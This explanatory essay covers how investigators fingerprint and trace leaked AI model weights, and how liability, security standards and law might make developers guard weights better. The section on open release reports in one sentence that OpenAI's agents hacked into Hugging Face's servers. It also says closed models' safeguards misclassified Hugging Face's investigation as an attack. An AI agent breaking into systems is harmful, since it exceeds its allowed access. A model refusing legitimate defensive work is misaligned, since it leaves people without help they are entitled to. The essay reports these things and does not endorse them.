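People who download a leaked model often change it. They may quantise it, which means rounding its weights so that it fits on a smaller computer, or fine-tune it, which means training it further for some task. Either change produces a different checksum, even if the model behaves almost as before. Investigators then need a model fingerprint, a property of the weights or behaviour that shows which earlier model the altered one came from.

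A model's weights can serve as a fingerprint because they keep traces of the random numbers from which training started. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared the original Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion weights, with a heavily rounded copy. On their scale, 1 means the two sets of weights are proportional and 0 means they have nothing in common. The copy scored 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

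A model's weights are set randomly before training, so two developers who followed the same recipe would still end up with distinguishable weights. The random start works like an accidental serial number, which plutonium lacks.

### Testing whether two models are independent

A similarity score between two models means little unless we know how often a score that high would occur by chance. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the two models had started from separate random weights.

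Their test relies on the order of the small units that make up each layer of a model. A layer of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 of them in one of its main parts. Before training, these units are interchangeable, so unit 17 of one model should resemble unit 17 of an unrelated model no more than it resembles that model's other units. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't change their order. The test has four steps.

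1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to every unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how nearly the pairs follow the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on, and convert the result into a p-value.
4. Repeat this for every layer and combine the p-values.

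If a layer had only five units, there would be 120 ways to pair them with another model's units, and two unrelated models would line up perfectly about once in 120 times. With thousands of units, a good alignment in layer after layer is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test identified all of them. Some of the results for Llama 2-7B appear below, with a simpler comparison of how differently the models predict the next word.

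| Model compared with Llama 2-7B | Derived from it? | p-value from the weights | Difference in predictions (log scale; nearer zero is more different) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first Llama-7B | No | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | −10.87 |
| Code Llama | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | −10.62 |
| Llemma | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | −10.24 |

Code Llama is descended from Llama 2, but its predictions differ more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models do. The relationship is still detectable in the weights. This is true even of Llemma, another descendant, whose further training amounted to more than a third of Llama 2's own.

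The test found all 69 pairs, but it could still miss about 4 per cent of such pairs, or somewhat more because many of the 69 share an ancestor. False alarms seem well controlled. Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same data from different random starts and compared them repeatedly. Of the 16 p-values, one fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

A greater weakness is that the exact p-values assume nobody altered the weights to hide their origin. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version of the test for cases where someone has, and it still recognised a model after they retrained individual parts of it from scratch. This version's results have no mathematical guarantee, although they behaved like proper p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs. Further training and deliberate changes can weaken any fingerprint. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*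 (2026) warns that a thief can keep a model's main abilities while hiding which model it came from.

The test also cannot show which of two related models was derived from the other, or whether both came from a third. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to go further by separating models of independent origin from those in the same series and those that share a base. None of these methods can detect copying when a model is trained only on another model's answers, because it starts from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir call this kind of copying invisible in the weights.

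### From laboratory test to routine check

Bin Adil and Aamir designed a tool that anyone could run on a laptop. It reads between 100 and 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file, which takes about two minutes, and compares the result with 37 well-known base models. It then returns one of eight verdicts, including that the evidence is insufficient. They tested it on 15 models whose makers had documented their parentage, comparing each with eight possible parents. The tool found all 13 true matches and reported no false matches among the other 107 pairings.

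The result is good, but the test was small. A tool with a false-match rate of 2 per cent would have had roughly a one-in-nine chance of passing it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held 2.9 million collections of files in July 2026, so even a rate of one in a thousand could produce nearly 3,000 false accusations if someone scanned them all. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error their tool could make, so they set its thresholds to reduce that risk, accepting that it would miss some real copies.

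Some other methods simply name the most similar candidate. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises this practice for its lack of statistical guarantees. These methods can name the wrong source if the real one is not among the candidates, a risk the American analysis of Libya's uranium also carried.

The most valuable models are missing from these collections because their developers keep the weights secret. An outsider who found a leaked file would need the developer's help to confirm a match, and a developer embarrassed by the leak might refuse to help or deny the match. Governments are tempted to do the same when asked to check their own nuclear stocks.

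But an AI developer could avoid this problem by leaving a fingerprint of the model's weights with an independent auditor before any leak. The fingerprints that Bin Adil and Aamir store take up about 1.5 megabytes each, far too little to reconstruct the model. The auditor would not have to run the suspect model either, since *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fingerprint read from the weights alone.

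### When investigators can only ask questions

Sometimes investigators suspect that an online service runs a stolen model but cannot inspect its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses the service's answers instead. The researchers send the same short random prompts to the suspected model and its possible parent, record the next word or word fragment each produces, and count how often the models agree. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way.

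Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the testers also query control models that are not ancestors of the suspect model. They declare a match only if the possible parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 40 per cent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 36 per cent. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. With 300 prompts, the same gap would arise by chance about one time in six, too often for the testers to conclude anything.

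Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it found were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real ones. Using more prompts identified more true parents but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up similarities with other causes, such as similar training data.

The reliability of a declared match depends heavily on the choice of controls. In the more varied of two collections, fewer than one in ten declared matches was correct with only four randomly chosen controls. In that collection, 383 of the 531 models had a parent, and a search among mostly innocent suspects would produce a larger share of false matches.

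None of the models had more than four billion weights, and nobody tried to fool the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that also works from a suspect model's answers, assumes that its owner has not adapted the model to evade detection. An error rate of 5 or 10 per cent may be acceptable when a company checks which of its products use a faulty model, but it is too high to justify punishing someone without further evidence.

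### A contested match

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei released the language model Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, which Huawei's competitor Alibaba had already published.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights vary within each layer of a model. They did this for four sets of weights in the attention mechanism, which relates words in a text to one another. Each set gives a curve from the first layer to the last, and related models should have similar curves. The correlations between Pangu's and Qwen's curves ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

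They also checked the method on models with a known history. The curves for a model that NVIDIA had fine-tuned from Llama 3.1-70B were almost identical to the original's. A Qwen model that Alibaba had converted to an architecture like Pangu's still resembled its parent.

Huawei's AI lab denied the charge, saying that Pangu was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The Decoder reports that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. It also reports that the accusing analysis had by then disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site where it first appeared.

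The critics also had evidence from Huawei's published code, which Zhang (2025) reports still contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied that it had used other developers' open-source code in the accepted way. That is a fair explanation for the notice, because a company can use another developer's code to run a model without using that developer's weights.

The correlation of 0.927 is suspicious, but it is far weaker evidence than the p-values of Zhu and colleagues. Twelve models are too few to establish how often independently trained models would score that high, and two smooth curves are much more likely to resemble each other by chance than billions of separate weights are. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9.

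The accuser's identity did not make the claim more credible. Zhang describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. But the measurement did not depend on trusting him, since Yoon and colleagues used weights that both companies had published. Any laboratory could have downloaded all the evidence, whereas the Russian scientists who checked the Rousse uranium needed a sample from the Americans. Bin Adil and Aamir nevertheless list Pangu as a dispute that no neutral party could check, and blame the lack of a maintained tool for such cases.

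Even a proven match would not have shown which model was copied from the other, because a correlation is symmetric. The order of publication suggested who might have copied whom. Weights do not decay, so nobody can date them the way a laboratory dates uranium from the thorium it decays into, although a model's knowledge of recent events roughly indicates when its training ended. A match would not have proved theft either, because Alibaba had released Qwen for others to use. Huawei was accused of misdescribing where its model came from.

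### Who lost the file

Identical copies of a model have identical fingerprints, so even a perfect match cannot show which holder lost one. A developer can put a different mark in each recipient's copy to tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues describe one method, which is to train the model to answer a secret phrase with a secret response. Anyone who knows the phrase can then type it into a suspect model to check for the mark. Ten such marks, each either present or absent, would distinguish 1,024 recipients.

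The mark would identify the custodian, as a charge of negligent custody requires, but not the thief. If hackers broke into a customer's computers, the mark would lead to the customer. The developer would also have to prove which mark it had given to whom, ideally with a list deposited with a third party beforehand.

Marks require extra training and may make the model slightly worse. Like the labels that Kristo proposed for nuclear fuel, they also cannot protect anything that has already left its maker's possession.

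Two leaks show how investigators have worked without a published marking system. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. Soon afterwards, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a public download link. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) names the user as "llamanon" and lists only the smallest and largest versions of the model. *Runaway LLaMA* describes a link to the entire package. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page.

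People could tell the model was Meta's without a statistical test, because forum members claimed to be running it and Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked. These accounts identify the leaker only by the pseudonym. An approved recipient may have posted the file, or someone may have taken it from one. Unless Meta had marked the copies, the weights could not help narrow the list of recipients.

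More is known about the second leak, a model called Miqu that appeared on 4chan in January 2024. The Decoder reports that users who tested it found it performed about as well as the best models from the French company Mistral. Some suspected a leak, and others thought Mistral had released it covertly as publicity. Its performance was poor evidence either way, because unrelated models can get similar scores.

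Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended the speculation by blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and saying that the leaked copy was "quantised (and watermarked)", according to VentureBeat. He did not say whether the watermark had led the company to the employee. Miqu is therefore a real case of a marked copy leaking, but it does not yet show that marking can identify the source of a leak.

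Mensch also said that Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2. A year later, Zhu and colleagues confirmed the connection from the weights. Their p-value for Miqu and Llama 2-70B was below 10⁻³⁰⁰, compared with 0.57 for Llama 2-70B and the unrelated Llama 3.1-70B. Yet investigators with only this test would have traced Miqu to Meta, which had published Llama 2 itself, rather than to Mistral's customer, which had held the leaked weights. Laboratory analysis of the uranium at Vinca would have misled investigators in the same way.

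An inventory would not have revealed either leak. If thieves take a kilogram of plutonium, a careful inventory can show that it is missing even if nobody saw the theft. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the holder can notice only the copying itself, perhaps from an unusual data transfer or a record of who opened the file. Seventy billion weights stored at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

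Leaked weights can also be copied, so seizing one copy of LLaMA would leave the others in circulation. The Chisinau ampoule was a single object, and nobody else could buy it after Moldovan police seized it. Once a model is freely available, having it is hardly evidence of any link to the original leaker, so a trail from a later crime back to the custodian may run through thousands of strangers or end partway.

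### Whether a leaked model did the harm

A nuclear explosion scatters its fuel, which laboratories can analyse. After an attack planned with an AI model, investigators may have only what the model helped to produce, such as a fraudulent message, a malicious program, or a poison that was made from the model's instructions but contains no trace of its weights.

Text can carry a watermark. In a common scheme, the software that runs the model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary at each step and slightly favours one part. If that part is half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about seven. A text with 130 would almost certainly be marked.

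But the software adds this mark as it picks each word, and a thief with the weights can use different software. Zhu and colleagues therefore consider such watermarks inapplicable to models with public weights. Researchers have trained models to produce watermarked text themselves, but further training can remove this ability. A watermark may also point to the wrong source. Yoon and colleagues note that attackers have imitated one to frame an innocent provider.

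The provenance tests do not fill the gap. Nikolić and colleagues can query a suspect model 3,000 times with prompts they choose. A fraudulent e-mail gives investigators only one output, from a prompt they have never seen, and a person may have rewritten it afterwards.

Investigators could look for a model's characteristic style, but this method is unreliable when the model wrote very few of the texts being checked. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of texts from the leaked model and 1 per cent of all others. If the leaked model wrote one in every 10,000 of the texts checked, fewer than one in a hundred flagged texts would come from it.

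Even a perfect detector could identify only the model that wrote a text, not the specific copy. If the developer also sells access to the model, the text may have come from that service. The developer can search its records for the request, and finding none would make a leaked copy more likely. A copy running on private hardware leaves no records with the developer, and its user can delete any records stored on the machine.

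Code is no easier to trace. Different models may write similar programs, and programmers edit and combine the output. When attackers use a program to break into a hospital's computers, investigators can study how it works and where it sent the data. This may lead to the attackers, but it rarely shows which model, if any, they used.

The best evidence would probably come from a seized computer that still held both the weights and a record of the conversations. Investigators could match the file to a model and perhaps find a mark identifying who had been given that copy. But they would first have to find the computer by using informers, tracing payments or intercepting messages, as in ordinary terrorism cases. They would also have to consider whether the leaked model had made any difference. If a freely available model would have given the same help, the custodian could admit that its security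 was poor and still plausibly deny that the leak had caused the harm.

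## Would accountability make holders of model weights more careful?

A company, rather than a government, would usually have held the stolen model weights. A company answers to the government of the country where it operates and to people harmed by its carelessness, and its home state might have to answer to other states. Lawyers have written a good deal about the company's responsibility, but it is hard to find proposals to punish a state because thieves took weights from a firm on its territory, which would be the equivalent of punishing Pakistan for stolen uranium.

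*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) borrows heavily from nuclear policy, and recommends that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It also recommends that states cooperate on security, much as the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear stockpile out of self-interest, and that they agree never to allow the release of models with the skills of an expert virologist. It does not propose holding states responsible for terrorist use of their models.

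Under their proposal, a developer would be "presumptively partially responsible" if someone maliciously used its AI to cause significant harm, for example by building a weapon of mass destruction. The proposal is meant to make developers improve their safeguards against misuse. It does not specify whether this liability would also cover a thief who had removed the safeguards.

### Who could punish whom

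Governments have the most direct power over firms on their territory, which they can inspect, fine and prosecute. They may be reluctant to use it against a company they rely on to stay ahead of a rival country. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the loss of competitiveness from some security measures would outweigh their benefits.

Victims could sue a developer whose stolen model was used to harm them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that American courts would judge a theft of weights under negligence law. Products liability covers only products that a firm has sold or distributed, and a model stolen from storage has been neither. In one of his examples, an employee steals a model that the developer failed to protect from its own staff and uses it to kill many people. Courts sometimes hold only the criminal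 responsible for a crime, but Ramakrishnan notes that they often don't excuse the defendant for this reason when the criminal stole something dangerous from it, at least if the harm was severe and easy to foresee.

His precedent involves a biological weapon. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people, including Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida. Stevens's widow sued the US government, alleging that the anthrax came from a poorly guarded Army laboratory. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a holder of anthrax has a duty to guard it against theft and criminal misuse. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million without admitting fault. It thus paid for a crime committed with material allegedly from its own stores, although the victim was one of its own citizens and the sum was trivial for a government.

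A developer could also be negligent in choosing whom to trust with a copy. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of a model intercepted on its way to a government laboratory, and one stolen by an employee of an outside tester whom the developer had not checked. The government itself would sometimes hold the copy. He cites a report that OpenAI has installed a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

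Other states would have to rely on due diligence, the duty under which Albania was held responsible for the mines in the Corfu Channel. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, extends this duty to harmful cyber activity launched from a state's territory. The duty is a poor fit for a leak of model weights, because the harm would probably come from a copy running in another country. An injured state would have to argue that the home state had wrongly let a private firm keep such dangerous weights without adequate security. That argument is reasonable but untested, and some governments, including Britain's, doubt that due diligence is yet a binding rule in cyberspace.

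The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, in *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility*, adds that due diligence is difficult to apply to AI because models are "black boxes" whose decisions outsiders cannot follow. This matters less for theft, because an inspector can check who is able to copy a model's weights without understanding how the model works.

Luo (2026) proposes using states' duty of due diligence to counter "grey-zone" operations, which are hostile acts that fall short of the use of force. States would meet this duty in practice by controlling computing power. Luo argues that governments should not relabel such operations as uses of force, or wait for harm and then rely on liability. On this reasoning, a state that let model weights leak would face demands for better regulation, not military retaliation.

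| Relationship | Who can punish | Under what rule | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government and a firm | Regulators and prosecutors | National laws on AI and security | The government may need the firm |
| Victims and a firm | Civil courts | Negligence | Victims must link their harm to the theft, and the firm must be able to pay |
| An injured state and the firm's home state | The injured state, through claims and countermeasures without force | Due diligence | Nobody has tested the rule on leaked weights, and the two leading AI powers have Security Council vetoes |

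### What counts as reasonable security

Before a court can call a firm careless, it needs some idea of what a careful firm would have done. The most widely used security scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough resources for one operation |
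|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable spy agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

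The scale describes how strong security should be at each level, but not which level a firm owes the public. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept protection against well-financed terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, which is probably close to level 3. They consider level 5 implausible for a company because closing every avenue of espionage could take years of extreme effort.

Some developers have set themselves comparable targets. In May 2025 Anthropic began protecting its newest model under a standard aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers, which left the most capable states out of scope. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security levels based on RAND's and raises them as models become more dangerous. A court would probably take such practices into account, because a firm that does much less than its competitors looks negligent, but a lax firm would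 pass that comparison if the whole industry were equally lax.

California has given these voluntary targets some legal force. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, shows that developers of the largest models must publish a safety framework and comply with it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework has to describe how the firm protects unreleased weights against theft by outsiders and insiders. Because the law sets no minimum level of protection but holds firms to what they publish, they have a reason to promise little. A firm can also lower its target if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and it may redact details for security reasons.

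The California law is weaker still on reporting. A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A firm that finds a hacker has copied its best model, but knows of no victim, has nothing to report under this clause. If the hacker's customers hurt someone six months later, the firm may never learn that its model was involved, so the 15-day period may never start.

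New York's legislature passed a broader rule, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version required developers to report a theft of weights that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report.

European law focuses more on the theft itself. According to AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the weights with cybersecurity measures and to report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code asks them to plan, at a minimum, for insiders and non-state outside attackers, and to report serious cybersecurity breaches,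 including the theft of weights, within five days. Fines under the act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Victims in Europe gained less. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, according to AI Standard of Care. The directive would have made it easier to prove that a developer's fault had caused an injury. Without it, victims depend on each member state's ordinary law.

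### What liability is worth to a firm

The condition that applied to a government guarding plutonium also applies to a firm guarding weights, with q again the chance of being held to account and L the penalty. Take an invented firm that could cut its yearly chance of theft from 10 to 4 per cent. If q is 0.5 and L is $2 billion, liability justifies spending up to

(0.10 − 0.04) × 0.5 × $2 billion = $60 million a year

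The firm has another reason to protect its weights, because competitors could use them. If a theft would cost it $1 billion in lost business, avoiding that loss is worth

(0.10 − 0.04) × $1 billion = $60 million a year

The second sum does not include q because the developer loses the business whether or not anyone sues. A developer's weights may be its most valuable asset, whereas a government loses little from the theft of a kilogram of plutonium until someone uses it.

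Protecting its business and avoiding lawsuits together justify the firm spending up to $120 million a year on better security. Liability changes the firm's decision only if that security costs between $60 million and $120 million a year. If it costs less, the firm would buy it anyway to protect its business, and if it costs more, the firm would refuse even with the threat of a lawsuit.

These figures are favourable to liability, and fairly ordinary changes can make the threat almost worthless.

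| Change to the invented case | Liability justifies | Lost business justifies |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $60 million |
| The firm is worth $1.5 billion, so the theft leaves only $500 million for victims | $15 million | $60 million |
| Harm is hard to trace, so q falls from 0.5 to 0.05 | $6 million | $60 million |
| The thief is a capable state, and better security cuts the chance of theft only from 10 to 9 per cent | $10 million | $10 million |
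| All three together | $250,000 | $10 million |

The lower value of q may well be more realistic. For a firm to pay, someone has to use the stolen model to do harm, investigators have to connect the harm to the model, and a court has to find the firm at fault. If harm follows two thefts in five, investigators make the connection in a quarter of those cases, and the court finds fault in half of the cases they connect, q is 0.05. Investigators can match a leaked file to its developer with great confidence, but they will often have only an e-mail or a malicious program.

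Victims must also show that the carelessness caused their injury. In the first case, better security would have prevented six thefts in ten, so a court could conclude that it would probably have prevented this one. Against the capable state, it would have prevented only one in ten, so the claim should fail. Ramakrishnan reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil considers causation so hard to prove that developers should be liable without such proof. Ramakrishnan replies that judges tend to relax the requirement when the negligence is clear. In one American case, a ship's crew noticed that a sailor was missing more than five hours after he was last seen, and the captain did not turn back. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but the shipowner still had to pay full damages.

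### When the harm exceeds what a firm can pay

Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its models cause even if it was careful. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* also argues for extending to AI the strict liability that American courts apply to unusually dangerous activities. The appeal is that victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a secretive company.

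Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability gives too little incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. A firm can lose only what it owns, so if a disaster would bankrupt it several times over, it gains nothing from making the disaster smaller. Under a negligence rule, extra precautions might persuade a jury that the firm took reasonable care, and then it would owe nothing and survive.

He gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among three safety programmes. The costs and risks below are his, and the other figures are calculated from them.

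| Programme | Cost | Risk of disaster | Expected loss to the firm | Firm's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

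Under strict liability the firm does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be best for society. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the firm could avoid all liability by spending $50 million, less than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic programme. A negligence rule therefore halves the risk in this example.

The same numbers also show a limit to his argument. If the court required the comprehensive programme, compliance would cost $200 million, and the firm would go back to the basic programme and accept the risk of bankruptcy. A demanding standard could thus produce worse security than a modest one. Real juries do not apply such a sharp cut-off, so a firm might still improve its chances by meeting part of the standard. But if a court treated RAND's level 5 as the minimum, developers could well stop trying to meet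 it.

### Firms that give their weights away

A developer may lawfully publish model weights for anyone to download, and nuclear material has no equivalent practice. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" because users can remove them. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open model Kimi K3 still trails the best American models but beats some of them at particular tasks.

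A penalty for careless custody makes most sense for models that would be too dangerous to publish, because a leak of any other model mainly harms the firm that lost it. It would be odd to punish one firm for losing a model when another had published an equally capable one. People who wanted to misuse such a model could download the published one, so the theft would add little danger.

Open release also has benefits. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit it. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. In one case that summer, reported by CBS News, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face used open models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work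 as an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that open weights have benefits and can help safety research, but consider it irresponsible to publish a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. They think publishing such a model may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to make biological weapons.

Negligence law can cover both published and stolen models, since a firm may be careless in releasing a model or in storing it. *Responsibility follows control*, a commentary on open weights, proposes dividing the blame by who made each choice. The developer decides whether to release the model, and whoever builds a product with it decides what data and tools it can use. If the weights are stolen, the thief makes that second decision, and the developer remains answerable for how it guarded them.

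Ramakrishnan points out that liability may nevertheless encourage developers to publish their model weights, which is the riskier option. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has records of who used it and for what, which victims of a cyberattack could use as evidence. If it publishes the weights, victims will struggle to show that the attackers used that model rather than another. However, a court might consider the publication itself negligent.

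The legal duties to guard weights also end with publication. California's rule covers only unreleased weights. The European code lets a developer stop protecting a model once its weights are public, and exempts any model less capable than one already available for download. The exemption is sensible, but it means that when one developer publishes a capable model, the code no longer requires others to guard their less capable ones.

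Even without a matching release, a stolen model may soon fall behind. An open model might equal it within months, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. If thieves would use the stolen model evenly over three years and an open one catches up after nine months, the theft accounts for only a quarter of the misuse. Cutting L to match would reduce the value of liability from $60 million to $15 million a year. A stolen model that can help make a dangerous virus remains just as able to do so after open models catch up, but its developer is no longer to blame for the misuse that follows.

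### What anyone can do after a theft

Nobody can recall stolen weights once copies have spread, and Hendrycks and colleagues call such a release irreversible. They suggest developers could announce that they have put hidden weaknesses in their weights, whether or not this is true, to make a thief hesitate to rely on the model. Such an announcement might deter a criminal gang more than a state agency with the staff to look for the weaknesses.

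Criminals often have an easier way to get a capable model. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Financial Times, describes a sharp rise in LLM-jacking, the theft of AI accounts and computing power. Google's investigators found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Other hackers, including a Chinese group that had previously spied on the United States, broke into companies' cloud servers and ran their own models there at the victims' expense.

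Developers can shut down stolen accounts, and evidently do so often enough that some sellers promise a free replacement if the first account stops working. Stolen access is therefore less dangerous than stolen weights, but it is cheaper to obtain, and better security for the weights does not prevent it. LB.ua adds that companies increasingly want to run specially adapted models on their own servers, which will then need protection as well. Each of those companies would become another holder of model weights, probably with less security expertise than the developer.

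Authorities have so far pursued people who steal AI technology rather than companies that fail to protect it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers, not model weights, and prosecutors treated Google as the victim. After the LLaMA leak of 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta to criticise its precautions. The next month Meta released the model's successor for almost anyone to download, so it can't have been very worried about being punished for the leak.

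Early reporting of a theft would still help. For a while the thief may hold the only stolen copy, and police have some chance of finding it if they are told quickly. Later, a warning would let hospitals and banks prepare for attackers with a better model. But a firm that expects a lawsuit has reason to keep quiet, as a government does after losing plutonium. Ramakrishnan warns that liability also discourages companies from investigating risks, because their findings can become evidence that they knew of a danger and ignored it, which exposes them to punitive damages.

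### When the thief is a foreign state

It may seem unfair to blame a firm for losing its weights to a major intelligence agency, which it could not be expected to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that trying to keep such an agency out would also be self-defeating. Chinese citizens make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues might not pass government vetting either. If the companies dismissed all these people, their skills would go abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site.

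They also fear that such secrecy could provoke a conflict, because a government that could no longer see into a rival's laboratories might assume the worst and attack. They expect the great powers to deter one another from racing to dominate AI, each threatening to sabotage any rival project that looks likely to succeed. They list the theft of weights among the milder forms of sabotage. A liability rule that forced firms up to level 5 would conflict with this strategy.

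However, a foreign state that steals weights can lose them in turn, or hand them to a group it sponsors. The developer cannot count on that state to guard them well. A match between the leaked file and the original would point to the American developer, while the state that stole the copy might go undetected. That state would deserve most of the blame, but other governments would have to establish its role through intelligence, as they would with smuggled uranium.

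If all thefts by states were exempt, careless firms would claim that a state had robbed them, and outsiders could seldom disprove it. A better test is whether the firm had reached the required security level before the break-in, whoever the thief was. A firm was careless if a state agency exploited a weakness that level 3 security would have fixed, but not if the theft took a billion-dollar operation. Governments could help firms meet the standard by sharing what they know about foreign hackers' methods and by allowing more thorough checks on staff, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

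### Insurance, audits and safe reporting

Compulsory insurance would restore some of the incentive that a firm loses when it cannot pay. In the invented case, a premium equal to expected claims would be $100 million a year before the security improvement and $40 million after it. Even the firm with only $500 million left for victims would then save the full $60 million by making the improvement, instead of $15 million without insurance. The United States has a similar requirement for nuclear power stations. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must carry insurance and share the cost of an accident that exceeds it, up to a limit.

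Insurers have little data for setting prices because few thefts of model weights are publicly known. They also dislike the largest risks. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' standard cyber policies to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks. Compulsory insurance might also leave AI development to a few very large companies, because a $100 million premium would be a heavy expense for a firm worth $1.5 billion.

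Audits could give firms a reason to improve security before any theft, without a victim having to prove anything. They should also be easier than audits of nuclear sites, because an auditor could attack a firm's systems and report the result without seeing military secrets. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of California's law would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, starting in 2030 to give auditing firms time to develop. The law as passed requires only that developers describe how they use outside assessors.

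The fines would have to be much larger to matter. If an auditor had an 80 per cent chance of detecting weak security each year, a fine of $75 million would give the invented firm the same $60 million incentive as liability. BillTrack50, which tracks American legislation, puts the maximum penalty under California's law at $1 million. With the same chance of detection, that fine for a single violation would give the firm an incentive of $800,000 a year to improve its security. The European maximum of 3 per cent of turnover is high enough, at least for a large company, since it comes to $300 million for one with a turnover of $10 billion.

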